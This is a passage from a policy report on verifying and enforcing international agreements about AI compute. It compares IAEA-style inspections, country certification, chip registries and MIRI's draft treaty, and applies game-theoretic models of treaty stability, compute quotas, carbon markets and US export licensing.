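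The IAEA has done what its rules allow. It told its members that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, for the first time in 20 years. Two months later, inspectors were still waiting to return. The agency's director general has suggested a gradual return, but Iran has ruled out regular monitoring under present conditions.

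Iran argues that it doesn't have to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. It accuses the US and Israeli governments of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and The Business Times notes that attacks followed IAEA findings in both 2025 and 2026. When the US State Department offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, Iran objected that the money could tempt inspectors to spy. According to Murphy, the United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that nothing technical prevents inspectors from returning.

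This is an extreme case, because few governments have had inspected sites bombed. But a government that feared an attack on its data centres might also stop supplying a list of them just when others most wanted to see it. The IAEA's earlier work still has some value, because governments know to the nearest 100 grams how much uranium inspectors cannot account for.

A similar gap might do more damage to compute monitoring. Inspectors can measure the uranium if they eventually find it, but if they return to a data centre after 17 months, they may not be able to tell what the chips did in the meantime, even though they can count them. The frontier run described earlier took only 65 days.

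### Certifying whole countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would oversee AI companies less directly than the IAEA oversees nuclear plants. It would normally audit governments rather than developers, and would certify a country if the country had adopted the common standards and could enforce them.

The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports and publishes the results, but it doesn't ground aircraft. The US aviation regulator assesses for itself whether a country meets the agency's standards, and can bar that country's airlines from the United States if it doesn't. In shipping, another UN agency audits states, and ports can detain or turn away ships from states that fall short. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money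 laundering, assesses countries' laws and whether the countries achieve 11 practical outcomes. It puts countries with weak controls on a grey or black list.

Certified countries would have to require licences from their national regulator for AI training runs above a certain size (perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP), the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 suitable chips. Data centres would have to account for the chips they bought, report frontier training by their customers and refuse to serve unlicensed projects.

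Other countries would impose the penalties, which could include refusing to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries and refusing to export chips to them. Certification could require a country to write these restrictions into its own law. A government would then need political effort to avoid enforcing the rules, whereas international agreements usually take political effort to enforce.

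This design protects secrets well, because foreign officials wouldn't have to enter the leading laboratories. A state without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared inspections to those of a lift company and said that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might not be as credible. The same problem would apply to the countries with the most compute, which would monitor their own companies because they could afford their own regulators and would have the most secrets to protect.

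Auditors may also find it easier to check a country's laws than its behaviour. The Financial Action Task Force reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, but that many still struggled to act on them effectively. The evidence on bank examiners suggests a similar risk. They rated the same banks differently despite having the same rules, and an auditor who read only the rules and staffing plans would miss such differences. The import restrictions might also be hard to apply, because a customs officer cannot look at a product and tell which AI model helped to design it, whereas airport staff can recognise a foreign airline. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods.

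### An international agency backed by access to chips

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also starts with national regulators but would let the international body check individual projects. Developers would notify their government before a frontier training run and submit a risk assessment, and they might eventually need the regulator's approval for the run. Data centres would report how customers used their chips. Independent testers would evaluate the model during and after training.

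An International AI Agency would make these national rules consistent and check whether countries followed them. It could begin with desk work, such as checking that companies had published the safety policies they promised and comparing those policies with the findings of government testing institutes. Later it could send a problem to randomly chosen chips, which would have to solve it within a set time. A chip that failed to do so might be in use for an undeclared training run, though the agency would learn nothing about the run.

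On-site inspections would come last. Belfield suggests that, to protect trade secrets, inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring features. He expects inspections to take a long time to set up, and notes that states agreed on the IAEA's standard inspection rules about thirteen years after the agency was founded.

A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency some leverage. Its members would export large numbers of the best chips only to countries the agency had found compliant. Stockpiling would help a country only for a while, because new chips soon outperform old ones. The exporters would keep the registry, which could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible, so each company would have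 a reason to check its buyers.

Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies is more likely than one that includes China. An allied agency could still stop a small country from becoming a haven for careless developers. But it would mostly verify countries that the United States already trusts, and denying chips would work least well against China, which makes some of its own.

### A treaty with American and Chinese inspectors on site

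*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much stricter. The institute wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all intellectual work. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse. Before a run began, a technical body serving all the members would see the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors would check that the developer used only training methods on an approved list.

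Every group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these chips, move them if necessary and send the technical body a register with serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The technical body would then use inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeated calculations to continuously check how operators used the chips. If it couldn't verify that use, the chips would have to stay off. Military and intelligence sites could have more automated checks and fewer visits from foreigners.

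National governments would still do much of the monitoring, since only they could search company records, question technicians and use the police to find hidden chips. But the two leading powers would have their own people on site, which would give them much better evidence than auditing each other's regulators.

Continuous inspection would need a large staff. Posting two American and two Chinese inspectors at each of the 451 promising AI sites that Xie and colleagues identified would take 1,804 people, and round-the-clock shifts would take several times as many. The 16-chip limit would also cover many smaller sites. The US nuclear regulator offers a precedent for a permanent presence, with two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, but those inspectors work for the host country's government.

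Read on its own, one article of the draft would also let either founding power, the United States or China, block a surprise inspection of its own sites. A council initially made up of these two countries approves such inspections, and the article that creates it requires consensus for any action the council initiates. Inspectors already stationed at declared facilities would remain, so a block would matter most for suspected secret facilities.

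The three designs place the main tasks at different levels:

| Task | Certification of countries | Agency with access to chips | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting standards | International organisation | International agency | Technical body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |
| Registering chips | National regulators, perhaps with an international register | Shared registry of chip-exporting countries | States file with the technical body |
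| Overseeing training runs | National regulators | National regulators | American and Chinese inspectors |
| Checking how operators use chips | National regulators and data centres | National auditors, with remote international checks | Continuous international checks on site |
| Visiting sites | National inspectors, or the organisation on request | National inspectors, later with international spot checks | National officials and resident foreign inspectors |
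| Punishing companies | States | States | States |
| Responding to a country's breach | Other states restrict trade | Other states withhold chips | Other states impose sanctions or disrupt the project |

### How far chips resemble uranium

This borrowing from the IAEA assumes that chips are enough like uranium. Belfield compares a training run to enrichment because both turn a scarce input into something more dangerous and need large, expensive facilities. The chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. He cites one to three companies at many steps of AI chip production, compared with between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each type of equipment that nuclear exporters control.

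Chips are also easier to count than plutonium. A plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1% has an uncertainty of 80 kg, ten times the amount that the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb. Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so measurement error can't explain a shortage of 400.

The use of chips is much harder to check. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, and fuel for a typical power plant needs further enrichment before anyone can make a bomb with it. A chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or running a model for customers, and its operator can switch between the two by loading different software. A country could therefore keep a large, fully declared stock of chips for ordinary services and switch it to training soon after expelling the inspectors.

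Slower connections between chips could make it harder to switch them from running models to training them. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster links than running a finished model does, according to the draft treaty. Inspectors could check cables more easily than software. But this would help only while developers lacked training methods that worked over slow links, which is one reason the draft would also restrict research.

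The hardest difference to manage between uranium and compute is that the dangerous amount of compute keeps falling. A bomb of a given design always needs the same amount of uranium, but better training methods have been reducing the compute needed for a given level of AI capability by a factor of about three each year, according to an estimate the draft cites. At that rate, a model that takes 16,000 H100s to train in 65 days would take about 590 after three years and 16 after a little over six. The number of chips would fall even faster if developers used newer, more powerful ones.

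A compute monitor would therefore have to keep lowering its thresholds to catch the same capabilities. The draft lets the head of the technical body change them immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, after which the council must agree. Each reduction would bring in more and smaller sites. According to the draft, data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, it is unclear whether those with 1,000 are, and finding those with fewer than 100 would be seriously difficult. If training methods kept improving at the same pace, inspectors would reach that range in less than five years.

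## Whether states would join and stay in

A national government can make a company register its chips because it has courts and police to enforce the order, but nobody can make the United States or China admit an inspector. An agreement on compute would therefore have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member would rather stay in than leave, even though no higher authority can punish it. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) points out in a study of environmental treaties that even the International Court of Justice cannot force an accused state to defend itself or to bear a punishment.

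### Why large agreements tend to be weak

The economist Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a problem. FAO works through one of his examples, in which ten identical countries suffer from the same pollution. The reasoning also applies to compute monitoring, as far as its benefits spread to everyone. Each country's net benefit is

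wQ − cq²/2

where q is its own effort, Q is the total effort of all ten, w is what each country gains from one more unit of anybody's effort, and c determines how quickly costs rise. With w = 10 and c = 0.25, a country acting alone chooses an effort of w/c, or 40. If k countries sign a treaty, they choose what is best for the group, which is 40k each. The outsiders stay at 40.

| Members | Effort of each member | Benefit to each member | Benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
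|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 9 | 360 | 16,600 | 32,600 | 182,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

The treaty is stable with three members. Each member gets 4,600 and would get the same if it left the other two in the treaty. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining but already gets 6,200 outside, so it stays out. A treaty of all ten is unstable because the first country to leave gets 32,600 instead of 20,000. The three-country treaty delivers only 12% of the gain from full cooperation.

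The number three comes from this particular formula. With other cost and benefit curves, anywhere from none to all of the countries might sign, although FAO reports that large treaties form only when cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway. Barrett's *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998) concludes that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but "small" can mean fewer than three or as many as 200, depending on the problem.

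A large treaty is more likely to succeed if it requires less of its members. Suppose all ten countries promise an effort of 50 instead of 40. A country that breaks the promise gains only 12.5 if the others don't react. That gain grows with the square of the effort promised above 40, so it is 200 if they promise 80 and 16,200 if they promise 400. A penalty slightly above 200 would be enough to keep all ten at 80. That is about 3% of the 7,200 each country would get, and their total of 72,000 would be higher than under the three-country treaty. Registering chips is a much smaller burden on a government than restraining its developers, so a monitoring treaty could probably work with much weaker penalties than a limit on compute.

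Plant health treaties show the same trade-off between wide membership and strong obligations. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* reports that the International Plant Protection Convention has 81 signatories but is weaker than the regional agreements. Under one regional agreement, a committee can recommend import measures by majority vote, and members must use their best endeavours to apply them.

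Members can also stay in a treaty without obeying it. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006) observe in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements* that economists have typically used the idea of self-enforcement to predict how many countries will take part. The Paris Agreement on climate change has 194 parties. Only 57 of them had submitted their new emissions plans by September 2025, seven months after the deadline, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026).

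### Rewards and penalties

Members could make an AI agreement more attractive by rewarding countries that join or penalising those that don't. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if breaking the rules leaves developers worse off than following them, careful developers gain a competitive advantage. Proposed incentives mostly rely on chips, trade, shared benefits or money, and different states control each of these.

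Control over access to chips gives a few governments unusual leverage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues identify TSMC, Nvidia and ASML, a Dutch firm that makes chipmaking machines, as chokepoints. US rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms make with American technology, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China*. The United States can therefore do a lot alone, though the Dutch and Taiwanese governments could make its controls much harder to evade.

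*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would need active participation from only a small group of states. Other countries would have a reason to join even if they disliked the agreement, because they would otherwise lose their supply of new chips. The paper acknowledges that this creates a hierarchy of countries and an incentive to smuggle. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which import many chips, might resent the conditions. China could see the agreement as hostile, although it would at least give China a way to earn the access to chips that export controls now deny.

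Such an arrangement also depends on the suppliers continuing to cooperate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a shared list of restricted countries, with an international authority licensing exports to them, and finds it difficult to guard against a member later breaking away. If that member makes a vital component, the others lose much of their leverage. A buyer that leaves keeps the chips it already has.

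Governments of large markets can impose trade penalties, so the EU has more power here than its share of compute alone would give it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites research finding that treaties have worked better when they deal with trade or finance and include enforcement. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that chip controls will lose their effect as developers need less compute to build a dangerous system, and proposes that democracies keep uncertified AI agents out of their markets. But a ban also hurts customers in the country that imposes it, and a government may not carry out a threat that would hurt it more than the breach did.

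The leading developers and their governments control most of the benefits that a treaty could share, such as AI services or a place in a joint laboratory. Sharing might suit them too, since it could win customers abroad. These benefits give states a reason to join only if outsiders can't get them. Published safety research would give nobody a reason to sign because it would help everyone, but a provider could cut off cloud services to a member that left.

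Rich countries could pay reluctant ones to join. In the two-country example, the country that gained from a common minimum could compensate the other and still be better off. With several rich countries, each would prefer the others to pay. The FAO notes the same problem with compensation for conserving biological diversity.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that countries hosting data centres could have leverage too. They compare a bloc with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI infrastructure to OPEC, the group of oil exporters, provided the bloc could credibly take that capacity offline. This may overstate the bloc's power. If world capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, new construction would replace a lost 5% in about 16 days, though customers who depended on those sites could suffer for longer.

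### Universal, allied and bilateral agreements

The smallest agreement covers nearly as much compute as a much larger one would:

| Form | Parties | Share of AI compute | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal body | Up to 193 UN members | Nearly all, if the main hosts join | States that refuse, and probably any strict duties |
| United States and its allies | Perhaps 20 to 40 | 72% to 90% | China |
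| NATO members and China | 33 | At least 82% | Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states |
| United States and China | 2 | About 82% | Chip suppliers, other hosts and most of the people at risk |

Treaties meant to be universal often fail to bring in the states that matter most. Finke notes that 190 states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it. India and Pakistan later tested nuclear weapons, and Israel is widely believed to have them. The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 parties but, according to War on the Rocks, still has no standing verification system.

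VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* reports an economic model in which splitting the UN climate talks into smaller groups didn't help, but negotiating with only the twenty or so largest emitters did. Compute is more concentrated than emissions, so the case for starting with a small group of states should be stronger.

Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on secure supply chains for AI, from minerals to models, is a precedent for the club of allies. It had 24 signatories by mid-2026, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in late June, after France had at first objected. A similar group could run a chip registry without waiting for a world treaty. But if it left out China, it would do little to reassure either of the main rivals, the US and China.

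In FAO's example, an agreement is easiest to sustain between two countries. Each would get 800 with a treaty and 600 without one, and the treaty would end if either left, so neither would gain by leaving. However, an agreement between the United States and China would not cover the roughly 3 million H100-equivalents in other countries. According to War on the Rocks, a real system would need cooperation from other states that host chips, cloud services or parts of a training run. The two governments could start with an agreement between themselves and use access to chips to bring in other states.

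### Whether a leader would accept monitoring

Sceptics doubt that the leading country would want monitoring, because if it expects to win a lasting advantage, monitoring would warn its rival and give the rival time to respond. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes a related argument against pausing work on superintelligence, warning that a unilateral pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

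Roussel and colleagues reply with a model of two states that each choose to race or pause. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they vary how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning. If it would be bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If the harm would be small enough by comparison, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In some cases in between, each state will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same. In others, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which is not what the sceptics would predict. The leader can afford to be careful because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake.

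The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Its result depends on what governments believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters and opinion polls as evidence that concern is rising, but a head of government could read these and still choose to race.

War on the Rocks considers a more modest bargain, in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance without limiting them. Each would be less likely to launch an expensive emergency programme in response to a breakthrough the other hadn't made. Both benefit from the warning as long as neither is confident that a small lead will last.

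The leader's willingness to accept monitoring depends heavily on how confident it is that its lead will last, as an invented example shows. Suppose monitoring would save each country 20 in needless emergency spending but remove the leader's chance to surprise its rival. That surprise is worth 100 to the leader if its lead lasts and 10 if the rival soon catches up. The leader then gains from monitoring only if it thinks its lead has less than about an 11% chance of lasting. The laggard would accept monitoring more readily because it has no surprise to give up.

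More information could also make a race more dangerous. Roussel and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and others, who found that developers who know too much about a rival's progress may spend less on safety.

### How growing compute weakens a pause

A government that has joined must also consider what happens if the other side cheats. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges an agreement's stability by how much the first country to break it would improve its chance of winning the AI race. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how the advantage of breaking an agreement first could grow during a pause, even if both countries comply.

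In Gan's main example, a leader and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their models for 36 months. Both continue safety research and keep adding chips. Compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only once a year because of diminishing returns.

If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would catch up with the paused leader in 12 months. Catching up would take longer than six months because at first 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to copy as it gets closer. If it complied for two years first, it would have many more chips and could catch up in 5.74 months, even though neither country's models had changed.

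Gan then asks when monitoring would deter cheating. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that advances without an answer gets 3.2, and one that keeps waiting while the other advances gets 0.6. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up with 1. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p

where p is the chance of discovery in time. This requires p to be at least 32%. Discoveries come at random, at an average rate of m a month, so

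p = 1 − e^(−mw)

where w is the response window, the number of months before it is too late to respond. A window of 12 months needs an m of about 0.032, and half the window needs twice the monitoring. But monitoring costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing instead of racing. That limits m to about 0.056, which is enough only while the window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below that after month 18.9.

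| Case | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting takes two months after a discovery | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

With half the monitoring cost, the example stops at month 31.8 because the pause would end before a cheating country could catch up. Matched safety research makes cooperation safer, which raises its value to both countries and makes cheating less tempting.

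Gan's main example may be too optimistic for the United States and China. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead, which is close to the lead Gan assumes. But Gan's follower does only as much independent research as about 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, while China has about 14% as much compute as the United States. A follower with 14% would fall between two of Gan's cases with better-equipped followers, in which cooperation ends at month 2.5 and month 8. The 14% figure compares national totals, which include a lot of compute that isn't used for frontier research.

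These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. They also depend heavily on the assumed danger. In Gan's development scenario, there is an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, and the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, restarting would be too dangerous for the threat to be believable. In a safer version, where a race carries a 28% risk, cooperation has less value and ends after month 0.1.

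The model includes the money spent on monitoring but not the secrets that monitoring might reveal. It also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself. In the main example, a follower that cheated from the start would move ahead, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first after the pause ended. Gan's more dependable finding is that if chips keep accumulating, a level of monitoring that deters cheating in the first year may not do so in the third.

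### How much doubt governments will accept

In Gan's example, a 32% chance of discovery is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. The other government might not accept that risk. To cut the chance that cheating succeeds to 10% at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from cooperating.

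The same problem lay behind the 1963 dispute over whether a nuclear test ban needed three inspections a year or seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a technical expert.

Suppose, hypothetically, that instruments detected 50 unexplained tremors a year and six were secret tests. If each inspection could establish for certain whether a tremor was a test, three random inspections would have a 32% chance of exposing at least one test, and seven would have a 62% chance. Seismologists could calculate these chances but couldn't say which was high enough. Three inspections might deter a government with little to gain from testing, but a leader who had to promise the public that nobody was cheating might find even seven too few.

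Better technology wouldn't settle the matter for compute either. War on the Rocks warns that domestic opponents could use any remaining doubt to demand more assurance, which would mean revealing more secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working alongside company staff could already make unapproved training runs very hard to hide, and that politicians are the main obstacle. The claim about inspectors seems plausible for declared sites but less convincing for a state that hides a whole data centre.

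### Conditions for ending or leaving an agreement

Governments may be more willing to join if they know how they can leave. Finke examines this for an agreement between the NATO states and China that limits the compute used to train a model. He assumes that members can't switch off each other's chips, so a member that broke the agreement would mainly harm its own reputation. AI would still improve under the limit, because developers could find better data and methods.

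None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed sets specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most instead cover what happens when a member wants to leave early. He compares several ways to decide when to relax an AI limit. A fixed date is easy to verify but is little indication of whether AI has become safe, and developers could use the time to prepare for a rush. Progress in safety research and in society's resilience is a more accurate guide, but members would find it harder to agree on.

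Finke therefore recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The members would keep the final decision, but a government that wanted the limit to lapse could refuse every proposal.

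A member could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke has in mind an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete. He bases the notice period on the fastest frontier data centre build so far, which took around four months. The period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI.

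Withdrawal clauses have a mixed record. The United States used one in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, citing threats from terrorists and hostile states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and governments still disagree about whether that withdrawal was valid. An open exit is still less dangerous to other members than secret cheating, because they have four months to prepare.

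Finke's five-year term is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Although Gan's agreement stops all capability research and Finke's only limits training compute, a five-year agreement would probably need reviews well before it ended. At each review, members could compare the growth in chip stocks with how quickly inspectors were likely to notice a breach, and then pay for more monitoring or shorten the remaining term.

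## Who decides how much compute each country may use

Countries find it harder to agree on compute limits than on inspections, because limits determine who gains from AI. Inspections can benefit both of two rival countries, but if a treaty fixes the total amount of compute, giving one country more leaves the other with less. A country with a small share might also fall further behind each year, economically and militarily.

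Allocation involves three decisions: how much compute the world may use, how much of it each country gets, and what companies in each country may use it for. Governments can make one of these decisions without the others. For example, US export licensing gives foreign countries shares of the available chips without setting a world total, and a rule on how much compute a laboratory must devote to safety doesn't require a national quota.

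### A quota shared by two countries

Suppose countries A and B agree to use no more than 10 units of compute between them. The next unit is worth 12 − q to A and 8 − q to B, where q is the number of units that country already has. An equal split gives each country 5 units, so the next unit is worth 7 to A and 3 to B.

Both countries gain if B sells A two units at 5 each. The two units are worth 12 to A and 8 to B, and A pays B 10 for them, so each country gains 2, for a joint gain of 4. After the sale, A has 7 units and B has 3. The next unit is then worth 5 to either country, so they have no reason to trade further.

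A would end up with 7 units and B with 3 however the treaty first divided the quota, but the payments would differ. If A had started with 2 units, it would have had to buy 5 from B for 25. Each unit of starting quota is worth 5 to the country that receives it, so governments would fight over the starting shares even if they agreed on the total.

Shares based on existing compute would give the United States about 72% of the world quota and China about 10%. Shares based on population would give the United States about 4% and China about 17%. Under a population rule, American companies would have to buy most of their compute rights from abroad, often from much poorer countries. Congress would be unlikely to approve that, and most of the world would have little reason to accept a rule that froze the present shares.

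A tighter cap also tends to concentrate compute. If A and B cut their total to 5 units, the price would rise to 7.5, and A would get 4.5 units and B half a unit. A's share would rise from 70% to 90% because A would outbid B.

### When it matters who holds the compute

This kind of trading suits carbon dioxide because a tonne of it does the same damage wherever it comes from. Compute may do more harm in some countries than in others. Suppose A's developers are careless, so each unit in A causes expected harm of 5 to people in other countries, while each unit in B causes only 1. Moving two units from B to A then adds 8 in harm, twice the joint gain from the trade. The equal split was already best, since the next unit would have been worth 2 in either country after subtracting the harm.

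A and B would still make the trade if the harm fell on third countries, because neither would bear it, but they probably wouldn't if it fell on B. Suppose B loses 4 in security for each unit A gains. B would then want at least 7 for the first unit it sold, and A would pay at most 7. Similarly, the United States and China may each value a chip partly because the other doesn't have it, so they might trade very little in a quota market.

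Trade could also create a new danger. If a dangerous training run needed 6 units, neither country could carry one out with its 5, but A could after buying more. A treaty would therefore need to limit the size of any single run as well as the total.

Another option is to base permits on risk instead of the amount of compute. If A needed five permits for each unit and B needed one, 30 permits would cover the equal split. With trading, A would use about 4.7 units and B about 6.5, which would raise the total value to them by 1.2 without increasing harm. But somebody would have to establish that A's compute was five times as dangerous as B's, and A would have a strong incentive to dispute that figure.

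### Permits aimed at safety and at efficiency

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes a permit system that accounts for each developer's risk. A regulator would cap the compute available for high-stakes training runs in a given period, and developers would need permits to use it. Independent evaluations would determine each developer's risk multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need permits for 1.5 × 10²⁶. If better safeguards lowered the multiplier to 0.8, the developer would need 47% fewer permits for the same run. Random audits and escalating penalties would discourage cheating.

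The regulator could auction the permits and use the money to pay for auditors and testing facilities in poorer countries. Christoph also suggests that groups of countries could recognise each other's audits. That would make the multipliers valuable to governments too, and a national evaluator might go easy on a domestic company, as US state examiners did with local banks. An international market would probably need evaluators independent of the developer's home government.

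*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a system to reduce AI's energy use and help academics and small companies compete with the largest developers. The system would cover only inference for consumers, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on training would harm research. It would therefore not directly stop anyone from training a dangerous model.

Each company in their system would receive free allowances according to the formula

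allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company would need for each operation. The regulator can use the assistance factor, for example, to reward clean energy or penalise earlier violations. If a company's output entitles it to 100 allowances but it needs only 80, it can sell the other 20 or save them for later. Bornstein and Bedi want the allowances to be free because they worry about "AI leakage", in which companies move to countries without the system.

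They calculate that a company would do less computing once allowances had a price. If a is the cost of an operation, b is the price of the allowance it uses, and k describes how quickly extra computing improves performance, the company's chosen amount falls from

(k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

With k = 1 and an allowance price equal to the running cost, the fall is 29%. This calculation treats the company's allowances as fixed, but the distribution formula gives more to a company that computes more. A company operating exactly at the benchmark would eventually receive enough allowances for however much compute it used, so the system would reward efficiency without firmly capping compute.

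Bornstein and Bedi acknowledge opponents' objections that regulation could slow growth and innovation or weaken national security. The security objection would be stronger against Christoph's system, which would limit frontier training directly.

### The EU's carbon market

The European Union has run a shared cap with trading since 2005. Power stations and factories must hand in an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can buy and sell these allowances across borders. At first, each member state proposed how many allowances its industry should get, subject to the Commission's approval. Governments gave out too many, and the price of an allowance fell almost to zero in 2007. In 2013 the EU replaced the national totals with a single cap that falls every year.

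Christoph reports that emissions covered by the market have fallen by roughly 47%. Subsidies for renewable energy and the 2008–09 recession also contributed to the fall. The early years are still a warning about letting each country choose its own quota, since every government had a reason to protect its own companies. National authorities continue to check companies' emissions reports, so the EU centralised allocation much more than monitoring.

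A world compute market would lack some of the advantages of the EU's carbon market. EU members already accepted common courts, and companies that emit too much are fined at least €100 a tonne. Compute is also growing much faster than emissions ever did. If world capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, a regulator whose forecast was three months behind would have the total wrong by about 35%. An overestimate of that size could make the cap meaningless, as happened with carbon, while an underestimate could leave new data centres idle.

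### American export licences

The US government already decides how much compute some countries can get. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the type of chip, its destination and the buyer. According to Mondaq, officials consider everyone involved in the sale, and whether the chips might end up in China or contribute to advanced AI or military capabilities.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have turned these decisions into explicit national quotas. It divided the world into three tiers:

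| Tier | Examples | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | No national cap |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country from 2025 to 2027, with exceptions |
| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Iran, Russia | Licences normally refused |

A country in the middle tier could have obtained enough chips for three of the 16,000-chip training runs described earlier at once. It could get more by signing an agreement with the United States, and approved companies could build beyond the cap. But the basic cap was the same for India, with more than 1.4 billion people, as for Malta, with about half a million. The rule also put Germany and Poland in different tiers, although both belong to the EU's single market.

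The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The administration had not issued a replacement when Mondaq published its advisory in 2026. It had instead made separate decisions for particular countries. In May 2025 it agreed to large chip exports to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with strict security and reporting requirements for a select group of users. That December it approved sales of some advanced chips to customers in mainland China, and Trump said that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds.

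The United States can enforce its chip export licences by blocking shipments or prosecuting exporters, powers that a world quota would lack. It can also make monitoring a condition of supply, as it did in the Gulf. But the countries that receive the chips have no vote on their shares and little basis for planning a data centre several years ahead. The licences also don't limit how many chips American companies can install at home. An international body might make the shares more predictable, but the United States would have to give up a source of bargaining power.

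### Shared supercomputers in Europe

European governments divide some compute by agreement. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body set up in 2018, acquires supercomputers and gives researchers and companies access to them. The European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members sit on its governing board, according to EuroHPC JU (2026).

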